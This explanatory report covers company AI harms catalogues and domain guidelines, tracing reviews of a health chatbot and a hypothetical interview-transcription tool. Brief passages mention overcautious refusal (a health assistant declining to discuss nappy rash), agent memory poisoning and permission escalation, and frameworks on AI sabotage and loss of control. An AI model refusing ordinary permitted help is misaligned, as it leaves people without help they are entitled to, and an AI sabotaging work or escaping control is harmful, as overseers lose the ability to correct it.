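# Company AI Harms Catalogues and Responsible-AI Guidelines: Contents, Use in Product Reviews, and Upkeep

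## What these documents are and who uses them

Many companies that build artificial intelligence keep a harms catalogue, a written list of the ways their products could hurt people. Companies also call it a taxonomy or a framework. The catalogue usually describes each harm, gives some examples and lists a few questions to ask. These companies also keep domain guidelines, which are written rules or advice for one field, capability or kind of product, such as health, synthetic voice or companionship chat. Reviewers, who come from outside the product team, use these documents to question that team before release.

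Before a product team releases a chatbot for health questions, a reviewer might ask whom a wrong answer could hurt. The team might name only the user who gets a wrong fact. The reviewer can then use a list of possible harms to ask about others, such as a user who leaves out the one detail that matters, a parent asking about a child, or a clinic that fills up with people the chatbot frightened for no reason.

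That scene is imaginary, but Microsoft ran a similar review on Copilot Health, the part of its Copilot assistant where people can bring health questions, medical records and data from wearable devices. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes one of the cases that worried the company, in which a user mentions calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight. Calf pain after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in a deep vein, and a clot that travels to the lungs can kill. Advice to rest and stretch would suit most people with a sore calf but could be disastrous for this user.

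### Harm, risk, mitigation, residual risk and incident

A harm is a negative effect on a person, group or institution. In the calf-pain case, the harm is what happens to the traveller who stays at home with a clot. The chatbot's failure to ask about travel is a system fault, and a team can spend months fixing faults without asking who gets hurt. Companies do confuse harms with faults. The two risks Microsoft names for Copilot Health are both faults: answers that do not rest on credible health sources, and conversations that lack the context for an accurate and safe answer. The person with the sore calf appears only in the illustration.

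Risk adds likelihood and seriousness to a possible harm. Many companies borrow their definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST does not set a formula for combining the two. Even a rare harm can affect many people when a product is widely used. People ask Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and Copilot, more than 50 million health questions a day. If one question in a million drew an answer that kept someone away from urgent care (a made-up rate), that would be about 50 people a day.

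A mitigation is a change to a product, its rules or its release that makes a harm less likely or less serious. For example, if the user consents, Copilot Health asks follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted and how bad it is. It also shows answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. In May 2026, Microsoft opened the product only to selected US adults. This is also a mitigation because it limits how many people a mistake can reach while the team collects feedback.

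The risk that remains after these measures is called residual risk. The user may decline the follow-up questions or forget the flight, or the chatbot may ask about duration and severity but never about travel. NIST wants companies to document residual risks so that the provider thinks them through and users learn of them. It also warns that trying to remove risk entirely can be counterproductive, because nobody can prevent every failure and the attempt takes resources away from worse risks.

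An incident is a harm or near-harm that occurs or comes to light once the system is in use. It is an incident if the traveller follows the chatbot's advice and collapses, and also if her sister ignores the advice and drives her to hospital in time. The company will probably never hear about the second kind unless somebody reports it.

### The layers of documents

The top level consists of principles, which are short statements of values. Microsoft's include transparency and accountability. Principles give a reviewer little help with the calf-pain case, because a team could call itself accountable whether its chatbot asked ten follow-up questions or none.

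An internal standard turns the principles into requirements that a team can meet or fail. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which the company rewrote over the past year, requires a team to first work out whether its product has capabilities or uses that call for extra assessment.

The harms catalogue lists the risks that teams assess. Microsoft's version is a central "risk taxonomy" that covers dozens of risks in categories such as security, privacy and psychosocial risk (roughly, damage to people's emotional and social lives). Microsoft calls these "legal and policy risks", which suggests that some entries concern the company's own exposure as well as harm to people outside it. Microsoft's report describes the taxonomy but does not include the entries, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missed medical emergency has a separate entry.

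Domain guidelines cover a narrower subject in more detail. Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers products that hold open-ended conversations and keep a memory of their users. It requires techniques to stop chatbots from behaving as if they were human, limits meant to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled, and stronger safeguards for young people. Google's content safety policies serve a similar purpose. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the areas they cover.

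The impact assessment is the only one of these documents about a single product. The product team fills it in, recording intended uses, affected people, possible harms and planned safeguards. For the health chatbot, one row might list adults with new symptoms as the affected people, a missed emergency as the harm, and follow-up questions as the safeguard. A reviewer can then compare the assessment with the catalogue and ask about any entries the team skipped.

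Companies added these layers over about eight years. Google published its AI principles in 2018, the same year Microsoft commissioned an assessment of how AI affects human rights. Microsoft wrote the first version of its standard in 2019 and updated it in 2022. Chatbots and image generators then led to a set of requirements for generative AI in 2023, and to guidance in 2024 and 2025 on systems that remember users, operate a computer or act with some autonomy (agentic AI). *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, found that early responsible-AI work often depended on individual employees who pushed for it, while studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs and formal internal policies.

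### Who does what

Microsoft serves as the example here because it has published a detailed account of how it divides responsible-AI work. The product team builds the system, tests it and adds mitigations. For Copilot Health, this was the Microsoft AI Health Team. A central Office of Responsible AI advises product teams and runs reviews of "sensitive uses", Microsoft's term for uses that require extra review because they could affect life opportunities, safety or human rights. Copilot Health went through a sensitive-use review.

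Responsible-AI champions are employees in product groups who promote responsible-AI work there and help colleagues apply the standard day to day. They know the product and the people, which an outside reviewer may not, but they could find it awkward to press an objection to their own group's launch. They work with division-level leaders who put policy changes into effect.

Those leaders support a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the business functions. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council, which holds oversight meetings every quarter. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, so the council is unlikely to decide most of them. Presumably it sets direction and people at lower levels make the decisions. A committee of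 the board of directors also hears regularly from the company's responsible-AI leaders.

According to Microsoft, legal staff join policy staff and engineers in checking that published model documentation meets the company's legal duties. They also work with product groups and the security response centre when an incident occurs, following playbooks the company has written for 13 topics.

The Copilot Health case study does not identify who approved the release. Google is more specific about models, stating that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, approves their release. For applications, which would include a health chatbot, Google mentions central expert risk reviews and "various" launch forums.

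### The four NIST functions

Microsoft organises its report around the four functions of the NIST framework: govern, map, measure and manage. Google uses its own headings, but the framework has spread well beyond Microsoft. Deng and colleagues cite two recent studies in which practitioners were adapting high-level frameworks like it to their own organisations.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) defines the functions. Governing means putting policies, responsibilities and training in place. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and how. Measuring means testing and tracking the risks identified in mapping, and managing means acting on the results. For Copilot Health, the rule that sent the product to review was part of governing, and identifying the user who leaves out the flight was part of mapping. To measure the risks, the team ran large-scale automated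 tests designed with help from clinical and safety experts, and had members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians judge the product. The follow-up questions are an example of managing.

A harms catalogue is used mainly in the map function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The case for outside reviewers comes from the measure function, where NIST calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

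NIST says the actions under these functions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. The framework is voluntary and leaves each company to set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop where risk is unacceptable, for instance where severe harms are already occurring. Short of that, two companies could follow the framework faithfully, find the same residual risk in the same health chatbot, and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. Microsoft adds its own "release" stage between managing risks and monitoring the product afterwards.

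On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment. The draft renames it the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The diagram accompanying the announcement still has the same four functions.

### How outsiders know about internal documents

Companies publish some of these documents, such as their principles and their policies on prohibited uses. The published documents are good evidence of what the rules are, but weak evidence of how anybody applies them. A company also has reason to leave out of a public document the awkward examples that a reviewer would find most useful.

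Transparency reports describe process in more detail, but the company chooses which cases to include. Microsoft describes three product reviews at length, covering its image models, an office agent called Copilot Cowork, and Copilot Health. All three end in a release, so they don't show what it takes to stop a product. The figures in such reports also tend to count activity rather than harms prevented. For example, 99% of Microsoft's employees completed a conduct course that covers responsible AI, and one of Google's testing teams ran more than 350 exercises in 2025.

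Some companies also file answers with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, under a voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Every company answers the same questions, so the filings are easier to compare than glossy reports, but the companies are still describing themselves. They also help shape the questions. Microsoft contributes to the OECD-led task force drafting the scheme's second version.

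Researchers who interview practitioners learn more about daily work, including the parts a company would not advertise, but their evidence has its own biases. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is people's own accounts of their work. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Most of the 161 concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI, and the review singles out laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic as places that still need study. Access is hard to get, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI are probably more committed to it than their colleagues. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which helps with access but is also a reason to look for studies by people who don't work in the industry.

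Leaks, the remaining source, can expose wording that a company never meant to publish, as when Reuters reported in 2025 on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. Leakers usually pass on what looks bad, and reporters then select from that. A leaked draft may be out of date by the time it appears, and readers cannot tell from the text alone whether reviewers ever enforced it.

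## Building a catalogue of harms

A company that starts a harms catalogue has to decide what to sort the entries by. The choice matters because a team that reads the catalogue will mostly look for whatever the headings name.

The category a company files a harm under can affect how a team responds to it. Suppose a company is building a tool that records and transcribes job interviews, then writes a one-page summary of each candidate for the recruiter. The tool garbles a good answer from a candidate with a strong regional accent, and the recruiter, who reads only the summary, turns her down. The company could correctly file this under any of four categories: lost income, discrimination, speech-recognition errors or employment law. A team that finds it under speech-recognition errors will probably improve the transcripts, while one that finds it under discrimination may ask whether recruiters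 should reject people based on a summary at all.

### What to sort by

The most direct approach is to sort harms by what happens to people. Microsoft did this in Harms Modeling, which it describes as an informal framework for product teams and compares to the threat modelling that security engineers do. Its list, *Types of harm*, has four headings: risk of injury, denial of consequential services, infringement on human rights, and erosion of social and democratic structures. The headings cover ten groups, such as opportunity loss and privacy loss, and 39 individual harms.

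A lawyer or a designer can use a list like this without knowing how the model works, because they can picture an injury or a refused loan. The headings should also outlast any particular technology. They keep attention on people rather than faults, although Microsoft's list does this inconsistently. Two of its three entries under physical injury, "inadequate fail-safes" and "overreliance on safety features", are possible causes of injury. *List of Harms*, an adaptation of Microsoft's list, has separate columns for the hazard and the harm, so inadequate testing goes in one and injury in the other. This seems better because a team can then ask what else might cause the same injury.

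Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, sort by how a harm arises between a technology and the society around it. They have five types, which divide into 20 sub-types:

- Representational harms, where a system reinforces demeaning or false beliefs about a social group.
- Allocative harms, where a system withholds jobs, housing, money or other resources from groups that are already worse off.
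- Quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups than for others.
- Interpersonal harms, where a system damages relations between people or their sense of control, for example by helping someone stalk a former partner.
- Societal harms, such as damage to politics, culture, public knowledge or the environment.

Separating quality of service from allocation helps the interview team. The tool can serve a candidate badly even if she gets the job, by making her repeat herself or change how she normally speaks. Shelby and colleagues cite research on speech recognition that found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Those figures are several years old, and current systems almost certainly make fewer errors, but a team can measure the gap on its own product before anyone misses out on a job.

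Eight of the paper's eleven authors gave Google as their affiliation, and Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) states that their taxonomy informed the company's pre-launch risk assessments, though it's unclear how. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, describes the company's own risk taxonomy. Google built it from research, expert consultation, experience with its own products and industry guidelines such as the NIST framework. It covers safety, privacy and security, along with transparency and accountability risks such as unclear provenance, where people cannot tell where a piece of content came from. Google wants it to clarify which risks matter most for a given launch and what might mitigate them. Google does not list the entries either, so it is unclear how many of the five sociotechnical types it retains.

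Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses much broader headings. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) sorts impacts into five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy, meaning people's freedom to make their own decisions. For each one, staff consider seven factors:

- likelihood
- scale
- affected populations
- duration
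- causality
- technology contribution
- mitigation feasibility

Anthropic does not define these factors further. "Technology contribution" presumably means how much the AI adds to what would have happened anyway. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) names the scheme the Unified Harm Framework and describes it as a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system, though several of the factors look like inputs to a risk score.

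Anthropic's main example is computer use, a capability that lets Claude operate software on a computer. Staff considered which kinds of software the model might operate and in what settings. Banking platforms and financial software could be used for fraud, and communication tools for phishing and targeted influence campaigns. In tests before launch, Anthropic also found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. It responded with stricter enforcement thresholds, new detection methods and the option of switching the tool off for suspicious accounts. It also adopted hierarchical summarisation, which summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together for patterns that no single interaction would reveal.

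Broad headings suit a capability like this because nobody has a ready list of what goes wrong when a model can click on anything. But most of the harms in the example require someone to misuse the model, such as a fraudster or a spammer, whereas the interview tool can harm a candidate even when everyone uses it as the company intended.

The framework leaves catastrophic risks to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. As of July 2026, that policy and a second compliance framework cover weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic lists discrimination, child safety and election integrity among the other domains it studies. A reviewer at a company that divides harms this way may therefore need more than one catalogue for the same model.

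Microsoft's newer central risk taxonomy sorts by legal and policy risk. From a heading such as employment law, a team can see which rules apply and, usually, whom to call. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its Responsible AI Standard, and the taxonomy supports the risk assessments that the standard requires. It also aligns with the company's "bug bar", which sets categories and severity levels for AI security flaws and harmful content, so staff should be able to file a problem that a customer reports after release under the heading the team used before release.

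Some harms break no rule. A candidate who spends an evening practising a flatter accent has lost something, but a lawyer probably wouldn't list it. The psychosocial risks in Microsoft's taxonomy might cover some of this. But Harms Modeling, which starts from people, is informal, while the taxonomy of legal and policy risks supports compulsory assessments. Companies seem likely to make compulsory the catalogue their lawyers need.

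Engineers may prefer to sort harms by where the problem starts. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's public catalogue, which had four categories: input (mostly training data), inference (when the model is running), output, and non-technical. IBM has since added a fifth, for agentic AI, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The networking company Cisco divides its list into two parts, one for technical threats and another for 25 categories of harmful content (*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Either scheme helps an engineer find the component to fix, but neither starts with the candidate.

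A company that keeps its catalogue in a database can sort it in more than one way. The AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses two classifications. One sorts risks by consequence. The other, which *The AI risk repository* (2024) calls the causal taxonomy, records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was expected, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. IBM's *AI risk atlas* also tags each entry as a traditional risk, one that generative AI amplifies, or a new one. It is probably best to store each harm once and tag it several ways, although someone still has to choose which view a product team sees first.

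### The parts of an entry

The entry on employment discrimination in Microsoft's table has four parts:

- The name is "employment discrimination".
- The description is that some people may be unable to apply for or secure a job because of characteristics unrelated to merit.
- The question for the team is whether the technology could affect recommendations or decisions about employment.
- The example is a hiring AI that recommends fewer candidates with female-sounding names for interviews.

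The name gives lawyers and engineers a common term. The description defines which cases count, and people will argue about the words "unrelated to merit". Clear speech may be part of merit for a call centre job but has little to do with it for a warehouse job, so the interview team would have to know which jobs its customers are filling.

The question is weak because a team can easily and honestly answer, "No, we only write summaries, and the recruiter decides." The question in Microsoft's entry on misattribution (crediting a person with something they did not do) is better because a team has to describe how someone could be affected if the technology incorrectly attributed an action to them. For employment, a reviewer might ask what the recruiter will do with the summary.

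The example is memorable but narrow. A team could test its tool with male and female names, find no difference and move on without thinking about accents, stammers or deafness. A second, very different example would help.

The entry also leaves open who gets hurt and how. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a companion page, deals with this through four sentence templates, for intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. Each one makes the team name a feature or a user, a stakeholder and a harm. For the interview tool, they might produce:

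- Intended use: if recruiters use the summaries to shortlist, candidates who give long, careful answers could lose out to candidates who speak in slogans.
- Unintended use: if a manager uses an old summary to decide on a promotion, an employee could miss out because of an interview for a different job.
- System error: if the transcription fails on an accent, a qualified candidate could lose the job.
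- Misuse: a recruiter could search the stored transcripts for candidates who mentioned children, and reject them.

These four problems are much easier to discuss than "employment discrimination", and perfecting the transcripts would fix only the one that is about accuracy.

IBM's entries, such as the one on hallucination (when a model generates false content), have a description, an explanation of why the risk matters, a public example where one exists, and links to related risks in other catalogues. A real example is harder to dismiss than a hypothetical one, and the links help companies that have already classified their products under another scheme.

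Entries can also record how a risk comes about. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, separate each risk from its mechanisms. Their entry on leaks of personal information had three: the model reveals something a user typed in, it repeats something from its training data, or it passes one customer's data to another. They had tests for the first two but not the third, which the entry showed as an empty slot. Such slots are very useful to a reviewer, who otherwise couldn't tell from the catalogue what nobody has checked. They also write that almost all of the 74 or more existing taxonomies name risks without showing how to test for them. All three work for Eticas, an auditing firm, and so have a commercial interest in this criticism, but it does apply to Microsoft's table, which has questions and no tests.

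### One interview tool in three catalogues

The table below shows where seven things that could go wrong with the interview tool fit in three of these catalogues. The placements are judgement calls, and another reader might move some of them.

| What happens | Microsoft (Harms Modeling) | Shelby and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool garbles a candidate's accent and she loses the job | Employment discrimination | Service or benefit loss, then opportunity loss | Economic |
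| She flattens her accent so that the tool will understand her | No clear entry | Increased labour; alienation | Psychological; individual autonomy |
| The summary credits her with something she never said | Misattribution | No clear entry | Economic or psychological, depending on the result |
| She cannot find out why she was rejected, or contest it | Loss of effective remedy | Loss of agency or control | Individual autonomy |
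| She has to accept the recording to get an interview | Forced association | Privacy violation | Individual autonomy |
| An old summary resurfaces when she applies again years later | Never forgiven | Privacy violation | Economic |
| Recruiters get out of the habit of listening | Skill degradation and complacency | Macro socio-economic harms | Societal |

Harms Modeling is best at identifying harms to rights. Few people building office software would think of "forced association" unprompted, yet Microsoft's example of it, a job offer that requires biometric enrolment in a company's meeting-transcription system, is close to this product. The catalogue is weaker on tools that work worse for some people than for others. Its nearest entry is "digital divide", which is mainly about access to technology. It lists misattribution under emotional and psychological injury, with an example about facial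 recognition in a police investigation. A team that read only the section on denial of services, where hiring appears, would miss it.

Shelby and colleagues account for the candidate's extra effort, and they mention job application videos as a setting where poor performance for some groups can lead to other harms, such as lost opportunities. But they define both quality-of-service and allocative harms in terms of social groups, so a candidate whose best answer was lost because of a cheap microphone doesn't clearly fit either category, even though she is also left without a job. A tool that made random errors at the same rate for everybody could look fine under these two headings and still keep many people from getting jobs.

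Nearly every harm fits somewhere in Anthropic's five dimensions, but the headings do little to help a team think of harms. The harms involving the accent and the cheap microphone both come under "economic", and a team would notice the difference only when it considered which populations were affected. The factors are more helpful than the dimensions. To assess causality, a team would ask whether the recruiter would have rejected the candidate anyway. Scale matters because one prejudiced recruiter affects one employer's candidates, whereas a tool that a hundred employers use could turn down the same person a hundred times. For this product, a team might do best to find harms with one of the longer lists and then use Anthropic's factors to think about them.

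All three catalogues also lack a way to identify the people a product might affect, and better entries would not fix this. The interview recording, for example, captures the interviewer as well as whatever the candidate said about her last boss. Microsoft therefore advises teams to identify stakeholders, including bystanders and others who are not customers, before they consider harms.

### Where the entries come from

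Shelby and colleagues give an unusually full account of how to compile a catalogue. They searched the computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and found 85 articles. They found another 125 by following up citations and searching the work of other organisations, then excluded 38, leaving 172. Two researchers recorded every description of harm in these articles. The team then merged near-duplicates, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", grouped the rest, and usually named each group after its most commonly cited term. They went through the grouping three times. About 80% of the articles described more than one type of harm, so overlaps were unavoidable, and the team advises against treating the types as mutually exclusive.

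A catalogue compiled this way has the same gaps as its sources. The paper acknowledges that the literature mostly reflects European and Western views and that it did not survey the work of community campaigners. Its recording also ended in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The paper mentions generative models but gives agents far less attention than companies now need.

A company can add material that academics don't have. Microsoft draws on threat modelling, adversarial testing, customer feedback, incident reports and outside research. For agents, it now has teams look for tool misuse, permission escalation (an agent gaining access it should not have), memory poisoning (someone planting false information in what the agent remembers) and interference between agents. These are faults or attacks, so a team still has to work out who gets hurt. If someone poisoned the memory of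 an agent that schedules interviews, for example, a candidate might never get an invitation.

Incident reports are the most concrete of these sources, but they are biased towards harms that affect a specific person at a specific time. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates individual incidents, does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement.

### What companies list and leave out

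Outsiders can rarely compare internal catalogues, so they compare public documents. The most detailed comparison is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by researchers at Virtue AI, Stanford and other institutions. They went line by line through 16 policies from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and eight government policies. They sorted every risk named in these documents into a four-level hierarchy, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories at successive levels.

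Among the researchers' 45 categories of risk, every company's policies mentioned harassment, criminal activity and two kinds of privacy risk. The policies agreed less on specific risks. The researchers divided harassment into 11 narrower risks, such as bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company's policies named more than six. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, named non-consensual nudity. In 2024, companies with only text models had less reason to think about that risk, so a company adding image generation to a text product cannot rely on its old list.

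No company covered what the researchers called "disempowering workers", which includes worsening job quality and encouraging undue surveillance. They found the omission striking because a US executive order on AI addressed this harm. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Some companies do consider harms to workers. The comparison covered acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model, and a company that sells automation is unlikely to forbid it. Internal catalogues can be broader. Microsoft's Harms Modeling lists "devaluation of individual expertise", with AI agents replacing doctors as the example. Microsoft was not in the comparison because the researchers found its usage restrictions too general to analyse. Policies also change quickly. OpenAI's 2024 policy was less detailed than its 2023 version on system security and some kinds of fraud,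 but more detailed on political manipulation.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a newer comparison, examined the documents in which developers set out how they handle the most severe risks. Most covered two to four domains from a list of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies did poorly at explaining what they had left out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for this. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, for instance that it be plausible, measurable and severe, but did not explain how the excluded risks fell short of them.

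Requiring harms to be measurable is worrying for any catalogue, since a team could drop a serious harm just because nobody has found a way to count it. At the least, a company should write down its reasons for leaving a harm out, so that a later reviewer can disagree with them. Similarly, Bagehorn and colleagues suggest that an organisation using IBM's atlas can document, for each product, the risks that do not apply as well as those that do.

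Comparisons like these used to require a new set of categories each time, but researchers have begun to settle on the 24 risks in MIT's consequence-based taxonomy. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, used them to label company statements. It counted vague phrases such as "privacy concerns" only when the company linked them to AI. It used a language model for the labelling, whereas the AIR 2024 researchers had avoided language models for fear of hallucinations. A company could do the same with its own catalogue, matching each entry to one of the 24 risks to see which risks have no entries.

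### How long the list should be

The catalogues in this section range from five headings to well over a thousand entries. Anthropic's five dimensions are easy to remember, but a heading like "economic impacts" is too broad to show which harms it covers. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* puts the MIT collection at 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to software that combines several catalogues, shows the software loading 556 risks in November 2025. At one minute per risk, a team would need more than nine hours to review those 556, while Microsoft's 39 would take about 40 minutes and could be covered in one long meeting.

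The number of entries in a catalogue can be misleading because it partly depends on how the compilers count. In AIR 2024, 60 of the 314 categories pair a type of discriminatory activity with one of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability. Another 72 pair a privacy violation with a type of sensitive data. Together, these 132 categories make up more than 40% of the list. They are useful to someone designing tests, who needs to remember pregnancy as well as race, but a product manager would learn little from reading them all.

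Catalogue entries need the most detail where a vague one would let a team stop testing too early. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published tests of whether a 2023 version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses that appeared earlier in its input. It revealed none when the prompt included no examples. It revealed them 51% of the time after one example of a model disclosing an address, and 84% of the time after three. A team whose catalogue contained only the words "leaks personal information" could have tested without examples, found no leaks and stopped there.

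Shelby and colleagues recommend a catalogue with several levels of detail because its readers need different things. Someone writing company policy may want to discuss quality-of-service harms in general, while an engineer building a test needs to know whose speech the system gets wrong. With several levels, both can use the same terms. In their own taxonomy, they kept the number of main categories manageable for a practitioner who knows little about harms. It is reasonable to guess that such readers skim long lists, but the paper did not test this.

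Software can also shorten the list for each product. IBM's tools use a language model to pick out the risks that seem relevant to a described use. This could save the interview team most of those nine hours, but the selection depends on the description. If the team writes that its product "summarises conversations", the model may well leave out employment discrimination because the description doesn't mention jobs, and the team would miss an entry it needs. One safeguard is to show every team all the top-level headings and use the software only to choose the detail underneath.

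Shelby and colleagues warn that a taxonomy, including their own, may limit practitioners' imagination and divert attention from harms it leaves out. Microsoft tells teams to add their own categories. For the interview tool, a team might add a row for candidates with cheap microphones.

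## Writing guidelines for one domain or kind of product

A catalogue that covers every product has to use general words, so one entry can describe very different problems. "Inaccurate output", a typical entry, covers a music recommender that adds an unsuitable track to a baby's bedtime playlist, which the parent skips. It also covers a health assistant's error that may lead the parent to give the baby the wrong dose of a painkiller.

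A careful definition only partly solves this. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a page of advice for designers, defines inaccurate output as content that is wrong, fabricated or without a basis in reliable sources. This definition barely applies to a playlist, which makes no factual claims. It applies to a health assistant, but the team must still decide which sources are reliable. The Copilot Health team used the National Academy of Medicine's published framework for judging health sources, which would not help the music team.

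The traveller with the sore calf is a harder case, because advice to rest would be accurate for most people. The design page covers this under "incomplete output", which includes answers that are technically correct but lack the context a user needs to act safely. Its remedies include defining the AI's task clearly and telling users when a response is partial. Neither would help the traveller, because she doesn't realise that anything is missing and the chatbot doesn't detect it. Copilot Health instead used follow-up questions that drew on clinical practice. A domain guideline can record a solution like that so the next health team doesn't need to work it out again.

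Two products that share a harm may still need different limits. While testing an image generator, Microsoft found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce unrequested pictures of children. The team made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Losing a harmless picture is a minor inconvenience, but a health assistant with an equally sensitive filter might refuse to discuss a toddler's nappy rash.

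### The parts of a guideline

A usable guideline needs six parts. For a health assistant, they might look like this (the wording is invented):

- Scope: advice about a user's own symptoms, medicines or test results. General explanations, such as how vaccines work, fall outside it.
- Trigger: the guideline applies as soon as users can describe a symptom to the product, whatever the team calls the product.
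- Required safeguards: the assistant asks about recent travel and surgery before it suggests that leg pain is harmless.
- Forbidden behaviour: the assistant never tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine.
- Worked examples: the calf-pain conversation, once with the question about travel and once without it, and a note on why the second version fails.
- Owner: a named clinician who answers questions about the guideline and can change it.

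A guideline's trigger needs to be a fact that a team can check. For example, the makers of a "wellness companion" can hardly deny that people type symptoms into it, even if they may believe that it doesn't give medical advice. Copilot is a general assistant, yet health questions dominate its use on phones, and nearly one in five health conversations involve someone assessing their own symptoms. A guideline that applied only to products sold as health products would not cover those conversations.

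Guideline writers can easily forget to name an owner. Without one, two teams can interpret the same line in opposite ways and both go ahead. At Microsoft, policy, engineering and research staff jointly maintain the guidance that turns the company's requirements into engineering work. This should make the guidance better informed, but a team with a difficult case still needs to know whom to ask.

### Core and scenario requirements

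Microsoft's rewritten Responsible AI Standard divides its requirements into two types to avoid having a separate rulebook for every product. Core requirements apply to every AI model, platform service (the tools for building and running AI) and application. Scenario requirements apply only in specific cases, such as frontier models (the most capable ones), agentic AI or sensitive interactions. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which includes working out whether any scenario applies.

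A plain music recommender would probably face only the core requirements. If the team gave it a voice and let it remember a listener's break-up, the requirements for sensitive interactions would probably apply too. If it could also buy concert tickets, the requirements for agentic AI would probably apply as well. The team doesn't have to look for a music guideline, because the requirements depend on what the product can do.

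The division also lets Microsoft add a scenario without rewriting the core. In 2025 the company set up an Emerging Technologies programme to examine capabilities that formal policy might not yet cover, such as memory and agents that operate a computer. The programme's early advice to product teams can later inform the requirements.

However, none of Microsoft's example scenarios is a field like health. For Copilot Health, the specialist knowledge seems to have come from clinicians and the sensitive-use review. Scenario requirements could also conflict with the needs of a field. A health assistant gives safer answers if it remembers a user's medical history, but memory is also one of the features that bring a product under the rules on emotional attachment. An unprompted question about a user's bad knee could be good care or the start of dependence. Microsoft has not explained how a team should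 settle such a conflict.

The standard's Developer Chapter covers technology that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. Its new Deployer Chapter covers applications that other companies built and Microsoft offers to its employees or outside users.

Deployers need their own chapter because they know less than developers do about how the application works and more about where people will use it. If Microsoft bought another company's wellness chatbot for its staff, it would have to rely on the developer's documents to learn the chatbot's limits, but it would know that an employee might worry about her manager reading the chats.

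Under the Deployer Chapter, the team first checks whether the use is "restricted" (not allowed) or "sensitive" (needs a review). The team then considers intended uses and foreseeable misuse, chooses safeguards, and records the residual risk and its reasons for proceeding. It must also plan for incidents and make sure people can override or halt the system. Recording the reasons is especially useful because a later reviewer can check whether they still hold.

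### The Sensitive Interactions Policy

The Sensitive Interactions Policy is one of Microsoft's sets of scenario requirements. It covers open-ended conversations, where designers cannot foresee every topic, and where memory and personalisation across sessions let something like a relationship develop. The policy would not cover a chatbot that handles a shop's returns and has no memory of past customers.

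The policy limits humanlike behaviour and emotional entanglement, and sets stronger safeguards for young people. In line with this, Microsoft's consumer products use system prompts (standing instructions to the model), classifiers that detect harmful content, and responses to signs of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Microsoft also restricts access by age and offers parental controls through its Family Safety service.

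Microsoft's summary of the policy covers its scope, its safeguards and some of the behaviour it restricts, but it has no worked examples. Teams need them because some phrases are hard to classify. A chatbot that greets a returning user with "I missed you" is clearly pretending to be human, but "I'm sorry to hear that" could be pretended feeling or ordinary politeness. A team that removed every such phrase might produce a chatbot that responds coldly to a suicidal teenager.

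Emotional entanglement is even harder to judge because it may not show in any single message. Someone might talk to a chatbot every night for three months and stop calling her friends, yet a reviewer could read each reply and find nothing wrong. Worked examples for this part of the policy would have to describe patterns over weeks, and a team would need a way to notice those patterns without reading everyone's private conversations.

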